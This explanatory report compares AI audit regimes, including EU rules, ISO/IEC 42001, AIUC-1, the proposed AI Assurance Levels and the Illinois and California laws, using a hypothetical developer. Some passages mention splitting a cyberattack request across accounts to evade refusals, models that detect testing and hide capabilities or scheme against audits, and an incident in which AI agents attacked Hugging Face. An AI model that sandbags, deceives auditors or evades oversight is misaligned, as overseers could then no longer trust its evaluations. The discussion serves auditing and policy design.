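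If Larkfield also sells a chatbot built on Heron, the AI Office supervises the chatbot too. The 2026 amendments let its officials order access to the system, enter Larkfield's premises, copy records and question staff. They may also appoint independent auditors, but the amendments do not require a yearly audit, so a company may never undergo one. Officials can enter only premises inside the EU, while most of the leading developers do their main work in the United States.

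The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers well. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which had recruited well by paying far above normal government rates and hiring quickly. The amendments promise the AI Office "adequate" resources but give no figure.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search are among them. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, which range from handling complaints to assessing and reducing risks such as discrimination and harm to elections. The company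 must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer questions and not try to influence the result.

Article 37 also sets conditions for the auditor. Some are stricter than the United States' rules for auditors of company accounts, but all of the conditions leave some questions unresolved.

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the matters under audit, from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it. | The auditor can still sell unrelated services, such as tax advice, for any fee. |
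| The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. | Ten years is long enough for an auditor to become very familiar with a client, and to depend on its fees. |
| The fee may not depend on the result. | The auditor may still hope for next year's contract. |
| The auditor must have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. | No higher body accredits auditors for this work. |

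The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the report must recommend improvements. The company then has a month to explain how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it can remove confidential information. The public gets no comparable account of a notified body's work.

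Companies published the first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms had carried out many of the audits. Several of the largest services received a negative overall opinion. This is less serious than it sounds, because under the Commission's audit rules a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 60 duties and a 98% chance of satisfying the auditor on each, independently of the rest. Its chance of avoiding a negative opinion is 0.98^60, or about 30%. A careful company and a careless one could easily receive the same overall opinion, so the conclusions on individual duties are far more useful.

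Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. A private firm would understandably hesitate to reach a conclusion before the regulator does, but the omission left readers without an auditor's view on the duties where there was most reason to doubt compliance.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the law passed, that a few powerful platforms might capture the auditors they paid. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits favour work a company can standardise and count. They may therefore push platforms towards uniform procedures for removing posts, whether or not decisions about users' speech improve.

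The lack of settled criteria makes both problems worse. The DSA requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but no outside standard defines what that means for, say, an algorithm that recommends videos to teenagers. Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who accepts them may mostly learn whether the company did what it planned, which is useful but doesn't show that the plan was good enough.

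The 2026 amendments make the DSA's risk assessment and audit the starting point for examining an AI system that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine. If a social network with 50 million European users built Heron into its service, an independent auditor would examine how the network handled the risks. The DSA would not require such an audit if a bank used the same model in its lending software.

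### Why platforms get an audit and hiring software does not

The AI Act's preamble defends self-assessment mainly on practical grounds. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers poses different risks. The lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They also let the Commission extend it to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

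The number of companies affected and the timing of assessments support this choice. The DSA's top category contains a few dozen services, but any small company in Europe might build a hiring tool. A platform can also stay open while its auditor reviews the past year, whereas a notified body has to finish before a product goes on sale, so a shortage of assessors would hold up every developer in the queue. The 2026 delay suggests that this worry was justified.

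The EU required platform audits despite a shortage of auditors. Soder and Oueslati point out that lawmakers went ahead although the technology was sensitive and the assessment industry was young. They also note that EU law involves independent third parties in assessing products as ordinary as syringes and boilers. Job applicants still need protection from biased hiring tools when certifiers are scarce. Self-assessment with a public register is defensible as a start, but it would be much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement if regulators rarely asked to see the files.

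The practical argument is weakest for general-purpose models. If the code's drafters were right to expect five to fifteen companies, there are fewer such companies than platforms that already have yearly audits, and they can afford to be audited. Soder and Oueslati argue that the cost is minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. They add that small businesses building on these models lack the bargaining power to demand proof of safety, so without an audit requirement they carry a risk they cannot check.

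Throughout the drafting, industry representatives opposed mandatory assessment before release. A common objection is that it would slow innovation, and pre-release checks can delay a launch. A yearly audit like the DSA's would not have to cause a delay, because auditors could examine Larkfield's decisions over the past year while Heron stayed on sale. The audit would come too late to stop a dangerous release, so it could not replace testing beforehand. But it could show whether the testing took place, whether anyone acted on the results, and whether Larkfield had a good reason for each exception it used.

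## Existing AI certificates and the proposed assurance levels for frontier AI

EU law does not require a yearly audit of Heron, but Larkfield can already buy certificates for some of its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are products that act for a user, for instance by issuing refunds. Neither shows whether a model such as Heron is too dangerous to release. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit to fill that gap, but at the time auditors had tried only the lowest.

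### A certificate for how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets out how an organisation should run its AI work: adopt a policy, assess risks, give named people responsibility, keep records and correct mistakes. It does not limit what a model may do.

If Larkfield's procedures require a risk assessment before every release, an auditor would check that staff carried out the assessments and that managers dealt with the results. If an assessment judged Heron's help with pathogens acceptable, the auditor would not normally put the 500 questions to Heron again, and the standard sets no limit on the number of dangerous answers. A company could therefore follow its procedures, judge the risks poorly and still pass. Larkfield also chooses which part of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for its customer-support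 department would not cover the team that trains Heron.

Tamura writes in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that a certificate can signal that a company prioritises ethical and trustworthy governance of AI. That signal may help a customer choose between suppliers, but it is weak evidence about their models.

Certification firms carry out the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the firms that apply to them. BSI, the British standards company, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. ISO (2025) published specific rules for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, as an addition to its general rules for certifiers of management systems. IEC (2025), the co-publisher, says the standard is meant to support certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says certifiers' staff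 need their own competence criteria because the market is new. iTeh's *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) says accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria.

ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. Some early certificates therefore probably came from firms that qualified before the AI-specific rules were final. The older general rules bar certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems, which guards against certifiers auditing their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

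### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1 deals more directly with behaviour. According to Sensiba, an auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to make it misbehave. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and updates it every quarter.

The results apply only to the agent under test. If a bank certifies a customer-service agent that runs on Heron, the tests show how well Heron resists abuse behind the bank's filters, but not what it could do without them or in another company's product. The requirements on catastrophic misuse also seem light. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, reports that companies must "implement or document guardrails". The bank can't retrain Heron, so letting it document Larkfield's safeguards instead of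 building its own is reasonable. But the evidence about the most serious risks may then be Larkfield's own description of its safeguards.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves its auditors and sells insurance for agents, roles that other schemes keep separate. It also earns more when more agents pass. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, AIUC's own team finds gaps and helps fix them before the audit. In February 2026, AIUC authorised its first auditor, Schellman, whose ANAB accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November, and that approval also came from AIUC.

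If AIUC insures agents it has certified, it also has a reason to be strict, because a lenient certificate can cost it money. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, favour looking more closely at having insurers pay auditors, for much the same reason. However, this incentive applies only to losses that a policy covers. A wrongly issued refund is insurable, but a chemical attack that injured thousands of people would probably exceed any policy's limit, and an insurer has little reason to measure losses it will never pay.

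In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the partners call their combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2 the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. SOC 2 is an examination in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over security and related matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that auditors will retest the agents every quarter. Desai's company sells these audits, but she cautions that better methods can't make a result credible unless the assessors also show expertise and independence.

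The pairing brings in a profession with ethics rules and long experience of handling evidence, but also with problems of its own. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes auditors who work from templates and may produce boilerplate reports. KPMG warns of undue influence and self-interest where audit firms have business ties to companies that sell compliance software. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

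| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A certification firm | An accounting firm | A firm that AIUC has approved |
| Who checks the auditor | A national accreditation body, if the firm applies | Other accountants, through peer review | AIUC |
| What the auditor examines | How the company manages AI | Controls over security and related matters | An agent's controls and its responses to hostile prompts |
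| What stays unknown | Whether any model behaves safely | How the company's AI behaves | What the underlying model can do outside that agent |

### Schemes that demand an outside audit only at the top

All three of these require an outside auditor whatever the risk. Some cybersecurity schemes instead let companies assess themselves at the bottom. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which covers military contractors, has three levels:

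1. Contractors that handle only basic contract information assess themselves every year.
2. Contractors that handle more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years, although some contracts accept a self-assessment.
3. Contractors on the most sensitive programmes must pass an outside assessment and then one by government assessors.

The European Union's Cybersecurity Act uses a similar structure and allows self-assessment only at the lowest of its three levels.

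Two features of the American scheme would suit AI. The Pentagon decides which level a contract needs, so contractors can't exempt themselves as employers in New York do. And a senior manager must formally affirm every self-assessment, which exposes the company to a fraud claim if the statement is false. A third feature would be harder to copy, because assessors at the second level check 110 written security requirements and frontier AI has no comparable list.

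### What a frontier audit would cover

The proposal from Brundage and colleagues goes further than these schemes by requiring an outside auditor at every level. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. The proposal defines frontier AI by performance instead of computing power, and includes any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best. It deals mainly with companies that keep their model weights private.

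Auditors would examine four broad areas of risk. The first is intentional misuse, which ranges from fraud and disinformation to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The second is unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files or a model resisting human control. The third is information security, which covers both theft and sabotage. The fourth is what the proposal calls "emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as encouragement of self-harm.

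The team compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every entry that involved frontier AI and very significant harm. This is mild evidence that the list is complete, since a record of past incidents can't include kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes in society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. It is still broader than the main American state laws on frontier AI, which, by the team's comparison, do not cover emergent social phenomena at all.

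For each area, the lead auditor would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Checking the hardware can help the auditor find models that the company has not mentioned. If Larkfield's data centres supplied 100 million chip-hours last year and its records account for 80 million, the company could have used the other 20 million to train a model that no auditor has seen.

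Auditing the whole company also guards against parts that are safe alone but unsafe together. Heron might refuse to plan a cyberattack in any single conversation, yet help someone who splits the plan into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Tests of the model would miss this, so an auditor would have to examine how Larkfield watches for patterns across accounts.

### The four assurance levels

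An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that the company is careless about safety.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack." | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
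| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test records, safety documents, staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule." | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size." | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
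| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, several separate audit teams | "The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Larkfield's rule on pathogens shows how the assurance levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would test Heron with private questions and read the rule. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun Larkfield's own test, read the release committee's records and ask its members what happened. An AAL-3 auditor could find out whether Larkfield had trained another version that failed the test and kept it for internal use. AAL-4 would address the possibility that Larkfield had forged the records.

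Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, as an example, defining a leading company as one that in the past year had a system within three months of the best. They leave open who should reach the higher levels, though they think AAL-4 might one day be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million or more and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

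In January 2026, the paper proposing these levels described only AAL-1 as achievable. It listed METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

AAL-1 is a doubtful basis for certification. At this level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and according to the proposal, people in some other fields would not call the work an audit. A law that required only "an independent audit" could therefore leave the public relying on Larkfield's word. AAL-2 is a better minimum for a top tier because it is the lowest level at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

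### Why access limits what an auditor can conclude

The levels depend on an argument by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that rigorous audits need both white-box and "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model, and grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

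A model can pass a black-box test and still give many dangerous answers in use. Suppose an auditor sends Heron 10,000 questions, drawn at random from those that users ask, and gets no dangerous answer. If Heron's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that Heron fails less than about three times in 10,000. If users send 100 million requests a day, the result is consistent with up to about 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

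Attackers make this worse because they choose their questions deliberately. Heron might behave dangerously only after an odd phrase that no auditor thinks to try. An auditor who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question push Heron towards a dangerous answer. The auditor can also train a copy of Heron on a few examples to see whether an ability it seemed to lack comes back. If it does, anyone who stole the weights could probably restore it too.

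White-box access also has limits. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights, and attacks that require the weights may lead auditors to overestimate the danger to the public while the weights stay secret. Ordinary access is better for some tests, such as checking whether Larkfield catches people who misuse Heron, because an account with special treatment would make the result unreliable.

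Brundage and colleagues extend the argument from the model to the company. Even an auditor with deep access to Heron can't learn from its weights whether the release committee read the testers' memo or whether a riskier model exists. The researchers surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, although a few have since worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Few assessments examined how companies make decisions, and the researchers knew of none that explicitly covered a frontier developer's safety culture.

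### Who pays, and who checks the auditor

Each proposed level requires more independence than the last. At AAL-1, auditors would make standard disclosures of their conflicts of interest. AAL-2 would add cooling-off periods, publication of the contract's terms and a requirement that auditors have several sources of income. AAL-3 is the first level at which someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. This order makes sense if independence should grow with the stakes, but it lets Larkfield pay for the only kinds of audit likely to be available soon.

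The team lists insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as other possible payers. It found little evidence on how well these options work, so it does not choose between them. It called for progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat experiment supports a common fund, but only combined with random assignment and repeat checks. Business customers are probably the weakest choice for catastrophic risks, because most of the victims might not be customers.

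Other safeguards concern the audit itself. Standard contract terms would make it harder for Larkfield to shop around for a lenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations whose founders include AVERI and METR, has drafted a first standard, AEF-1. It lets evaluators choose their own methods, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids fees that depend on the result. Under the proposal, Larkfield could correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditor would keep a record of Larkfield's comments. If Larkfield refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not examine.

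A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would then check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to be able to appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. They suggest several inspection methods, including having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would be closer to Gujarat's repeat readings than to the PCAOB's inspections.

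### Too few auditors and immature methods

Few experts are available to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and Apollo Research, one of the best-known groups, had about 15 to 20 staff. But there are also few companies to audit. If ten developers each needed a yearly AAL-2 audit, and each audit took eight people six months, the work would take the equivalent of 40 full-time staff. The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase in the higher levels, but a weak reason to have no requirement at AAL-2.

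Accounting firms could add people quickly. PwC UK (2025) launched a service that gives independent assurance over companies' AI controls, and the professional body ISACA offers qualified auditors and accountants a credential in AI auditing, according to Datacentre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. But the firms would still need specialists. As Desai observes, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence. An accountant with the new credential would still need a biologist to judge Heron's answers about pathogens. PwC UK also sells advice on AI risk, which it describes as distinct from its assurance service. Even so, a firm that sold both to Larkfield would have the same conflict of interest that Andersen had at Enron.

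Fear of lawsuits could further shrink the supply of evaluators. Most have little money compared with the developers, so they might turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. The proposal recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but it warns against blanket immunity, which could leave victims with nobody to sue.

Audit methods are a more serious problem than the number of auditors. Developers can change a model within days of an audit, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine an audit through sophisticated scheming. Those few months have passed, and the assurance levels designed to rule out sophisticated deception are still largely undeveloped.

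The proposal partly addresses this by letting conclusions expire. A certificate would state which version of Heron and which safeguards it covers, and it would lapse or drop a level after a material change. AIUC-1's quarterly retests apply the same idea more simply. Expiry deals with outdated results but not with a model that behaves misleadingly during testing. For now, auditors should probably be much more confident about what Larkfield's staff did than about what Heron can't do.

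### Secrets and missing standards

Developers have good reason to worry about opening their files to auditors. An auditor who can copy Heron's weights gives thieves another way to reach them, and one who also works for a rival might pass ideas to it. Companies planning a merger face similar risks, so they have a separate team read the sensitive papers in a closed environment and keep its members out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on Larkfield's premises, with different auditors seeing different secrets.

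Evaluators can also undergo checks. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside auditor examines the security controls on one of METR's testing platforms. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, so it does not show that they worked over the following months. Still, few developers would want to share secrets with an evaluator that lacked even a Type 1 report.

Some newer tools aim to protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried combining software called PySyft with secure chips, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. The evaluator could not see the model, and the developer could not see the test. A zero-knowledge proof would let Larkfield prove a specific fact about Heron mathematically without revealing anything else, but such proofs still need too much computing power to use at scale. The need for secrecy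 is therefore a reason to control access carefully and to be cautious about the highest levels, which give many more people access, but it is not a good reason to refuse staff interviews or to withhold records of past decisions, which auditors can read in a locked room.

The lack of an agreed standard is harder to work around. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors apply regulations, good industry practice and the company's own policies until better criteria exist. This can make an audit easier to pass for a company with vague policies. If Larkfield promises to stop at five dangerous answers out of 500, an auditor can catch it at six, but if it promises only to "manage biological risk responsibly", almost any conduct will pass. The team found that developers' claims about their safeguards are often this vague, and that their policies often set a very high threshold for what counts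 as an unacceptable risk.

The proposal mentions one remedy, in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies work out how companies can meet it. This would leave the most political decision to people whom voters can remove, but governments may take years to agree on a number. In the meantime, an auditor could report that Larkfield's policy is too vague to check, and a certifier could withhold the top-tier certificate until the company wrote a clearer policy.

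## The Illinois audit mandate and California's register of auditors

From January 2028, Illinois will require a developer like Larkfield to hire an independent auditor every year, but the state does little to control who carries out the audit. Larkfield will also still write most of the policy that the auditor checks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 sets standards for them, and SB 813 lets the state recognise expert ones. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that they do.

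### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315 and signed in July 2026, requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". A company falls into this group if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold.
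- It and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Because of the revenue condition, a start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a very capable model and avoid the audit if it had not sold much yet. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released.

The Act deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

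This is narrower than it looks. If a criminal directed Heron through each step of an attack on a hospital's network, the attack probably wouldn't count, however many patients died, because a human would be supervising Heron. Harm that builds up over thousands of separate conversations doesn't count either.

Unlike New York City, Illinois will at least know which companies its mandate covers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly statement naming themselves and their main owners, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

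### What the auditor checks

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains most of the safety duties. Larkfield must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

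Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit could involve more than checking paperwork. If Larkfield advertises that Heron refuses to help with biological weapons, an auditor who must judge compliance with the whole section has a reason to check whether it does. But a reasonable statement made in good faith does not break the rule, and the auditor has to decide only whether Larkfield "substantially complied". A cautious auditor might confirm that someone at Larkfield had grounds for the claim without testing Heron.

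The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section, so the audit does not directly cover it. The omission is strange, since a company has a reason to keep such incidents quiet. An auditor could still raise the matter indirectly, because Larkfield's framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from Section 10 and recommend improvements. It must also assess Larkfield's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. This assessment may be the most useful part of the audit. An auditor who asked whether Larkfield's head of safety had ever delayed a release might find that the person had no more power to stop work than Ed Pierson had at Boeing.

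The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though there are no detailed criteria for frontier AI yet. Auditors must have shown competence and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not accredit them, however, so Larkfield is the first to judge whether its own auditor is good enough.

### Fees, access and redactions

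Larkfield may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can work for one client or how much of its income can come from that client, so the auditor can still hope for repeat business.

Illinois already charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could add the cost of the audits to that charge and have the state choose the auditors, which would bring the scheme much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

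The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything Larkfield publishes under the Act. That clearly covers documents, but the Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether it also covers Heron's weights, a version of Heron without its filters, or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue for access to all of these, but Larkfield can choose an auditor who won't ask for them.

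Larkfield may also impose security rules that restrict note-taking, require the auditor to work on Larkfield's premises, and forbid anyone to copy or remove documents. Such rules make theft harder, but they could also make it impossible to check the audit later, because inspectors such as those at the PCAOB work from the auditor's files.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask to see the report still get a redacted version, and the Act gives them no right to demand an unredacted one. But it exempts any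 unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

Hiding some details from the public is sensible, but the case for hiding them from the state is much weaker. The same officials already receive confidential summaries of the risks from Larkfield's internal models, and the Act requires them to guard that information closely.

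Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an AAL-2 audit would cost about that much or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved, although the higher penalty for later violations would make repeatedly skipping audits expensive. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, not to an auditor who signs a careless report.

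### California's standards for auditors

AB 1405 is an attempt to regulate the auditors themselves. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would include a voluntary audit of whether Larkfield follows California's frontier AI law, but probably not a test of Heron unrelated to any legal duty.

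To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its qualifications and describes its methods and the standards it applies. The agency does not have to test the auditor's competence and must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement, so registration is much weaker than accreditation. The register is useful mainly because anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

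AB 1405 is stricter than the Illinois Act about self-review, recent employees and job negotiations, but the Illinois Act is stricter about financial ties. The table applies both laws to some auditors Larkfield might hire.

| Situation | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| The audit firm owns shares in Larkfield | Banned | Banned if the stake could reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
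| The audit firm designed the misuse filters it will assess | No specific rule | Banned |
| A member of the audit team left Larkfield's safety team six months ago | The report must disclose any conflict | Banned if the old job materially involved what the audit covers |
| A member of the audit team is negotiating for a job at Larkfield | The report must disclose any conflict | Banned |
| The fee is higher if Larkfield passes | Banned | No specific rule, but probably an impairing interest |
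| Most of the audit firm's income comes from Larkfield | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| The lead auditor joins Larkfield a week after signing the report | No rule | No rule |

Illinois' reference to generally accepted auditing standards might rule out more of these arrangements than the table suggests. Accountants' standards, for instance, require auditors to be independent, but it is unclear how far they would bind a technical firm that employs no accountants.

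The last row shows the most important change from an earlier draft of AB 1405. A March 2026 version, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars job talks only while the audit is under way, so a lead auditor could sign a favourable report and call Larkfield's recruiters the next day. The hope of a job could affect the auditor's judgement even if nobody had discussed one beforehand.

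Dropping the ban left California with a cooling-off period in only one direction, but there are reasonable arguments for the decision. The ban might have deterred experts in a field already short of them. The draft also had to make an exception to California's long-standing rule against agreements that stop people from changing jobs. A shorter ban that applied only to lead auditors would have largely addressed these concerns.

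Other changes made the law stronger. The final version explicitly bans self-review, which the March draft did not. It also covers voluntary audits, while the March draft covered only audits that a state law required. That limit would have left out most audits of frontier developers, because California requires none. However, the final version narrows the 12-month bar on former employees to those whose work materially involved what the audit covers, and it drops a clause that forbade auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report.

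The final law also requires the auditor to state what it did not assess and to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access it had. A prominent statement like this would have warned readers of New York City's bias audits that demographic data was missing. But California's auditors do not have to give their reports to anyone except the auditee. A bank that wanted to build on Heron would see the list of gaps only if Larkfield chose to share it.

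Under CalMatters' text of the law, licensed accountants must still register, but they count as meeting the independence standards if they follow the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's ethics code and attestation standards. A similar provision covers the contents of their reports. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

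The exemption spares accounting firms a second set of rules, and their own rules on conflicts are far more detailed than California's. But it also covers the requirement that an audit team have the specialised expertise the job needs. An accountancy board would then have to decide whether a firm knew enough about misuse filters or biological weapons, which is far from its usual work.

### What SB 813 adds

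SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), meaning that they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain which tests and methods they would use. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

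An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result. When it draws up its criteria, the agency must also consider whether an IVO has any operational or management dependence on that company. This might cover problems that rules about shares and fees do not. In 2026 the evaluation group METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits were not a fee, but METR depended on OpenAI for the means to do the work. The agency will have to decide whether an IVO could accept such an arrangement.

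Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework, and the law explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. It does give developers one reason to hire one. If someone sues Larkfield over harm from Heron, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because a good audit could help Larkfield in court and a bad one could help the person suing, companies that expect to do well have the most reason to ask for an audit. Some New York employers, facing a similar risk, did not post their audits.

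The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help choose the standards. The engineers know where the models are likely to fail, but their employers would benefit from easy standards, so it would help if the agency explained publicly which of the engineers' suggestions it adopted.

### One release under both laws

Suppose Larkfield is based in San Francisco and earns $2 billion a year. Its framework contains the pathogen rule, which sets a limit of five useful answers out of 500. In early 2029 its staff test a new model, Heron 2, and count seven. A manager decides that three of the answers contain only textbook knowledge, which reduces the count to four. The release committee sees only the count of four, and Larkfield announces that Heron 2 passed. Later that year Larkfield hires a registered firm for one audit that covers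 both the Illinois Act and California's frontier AI law.

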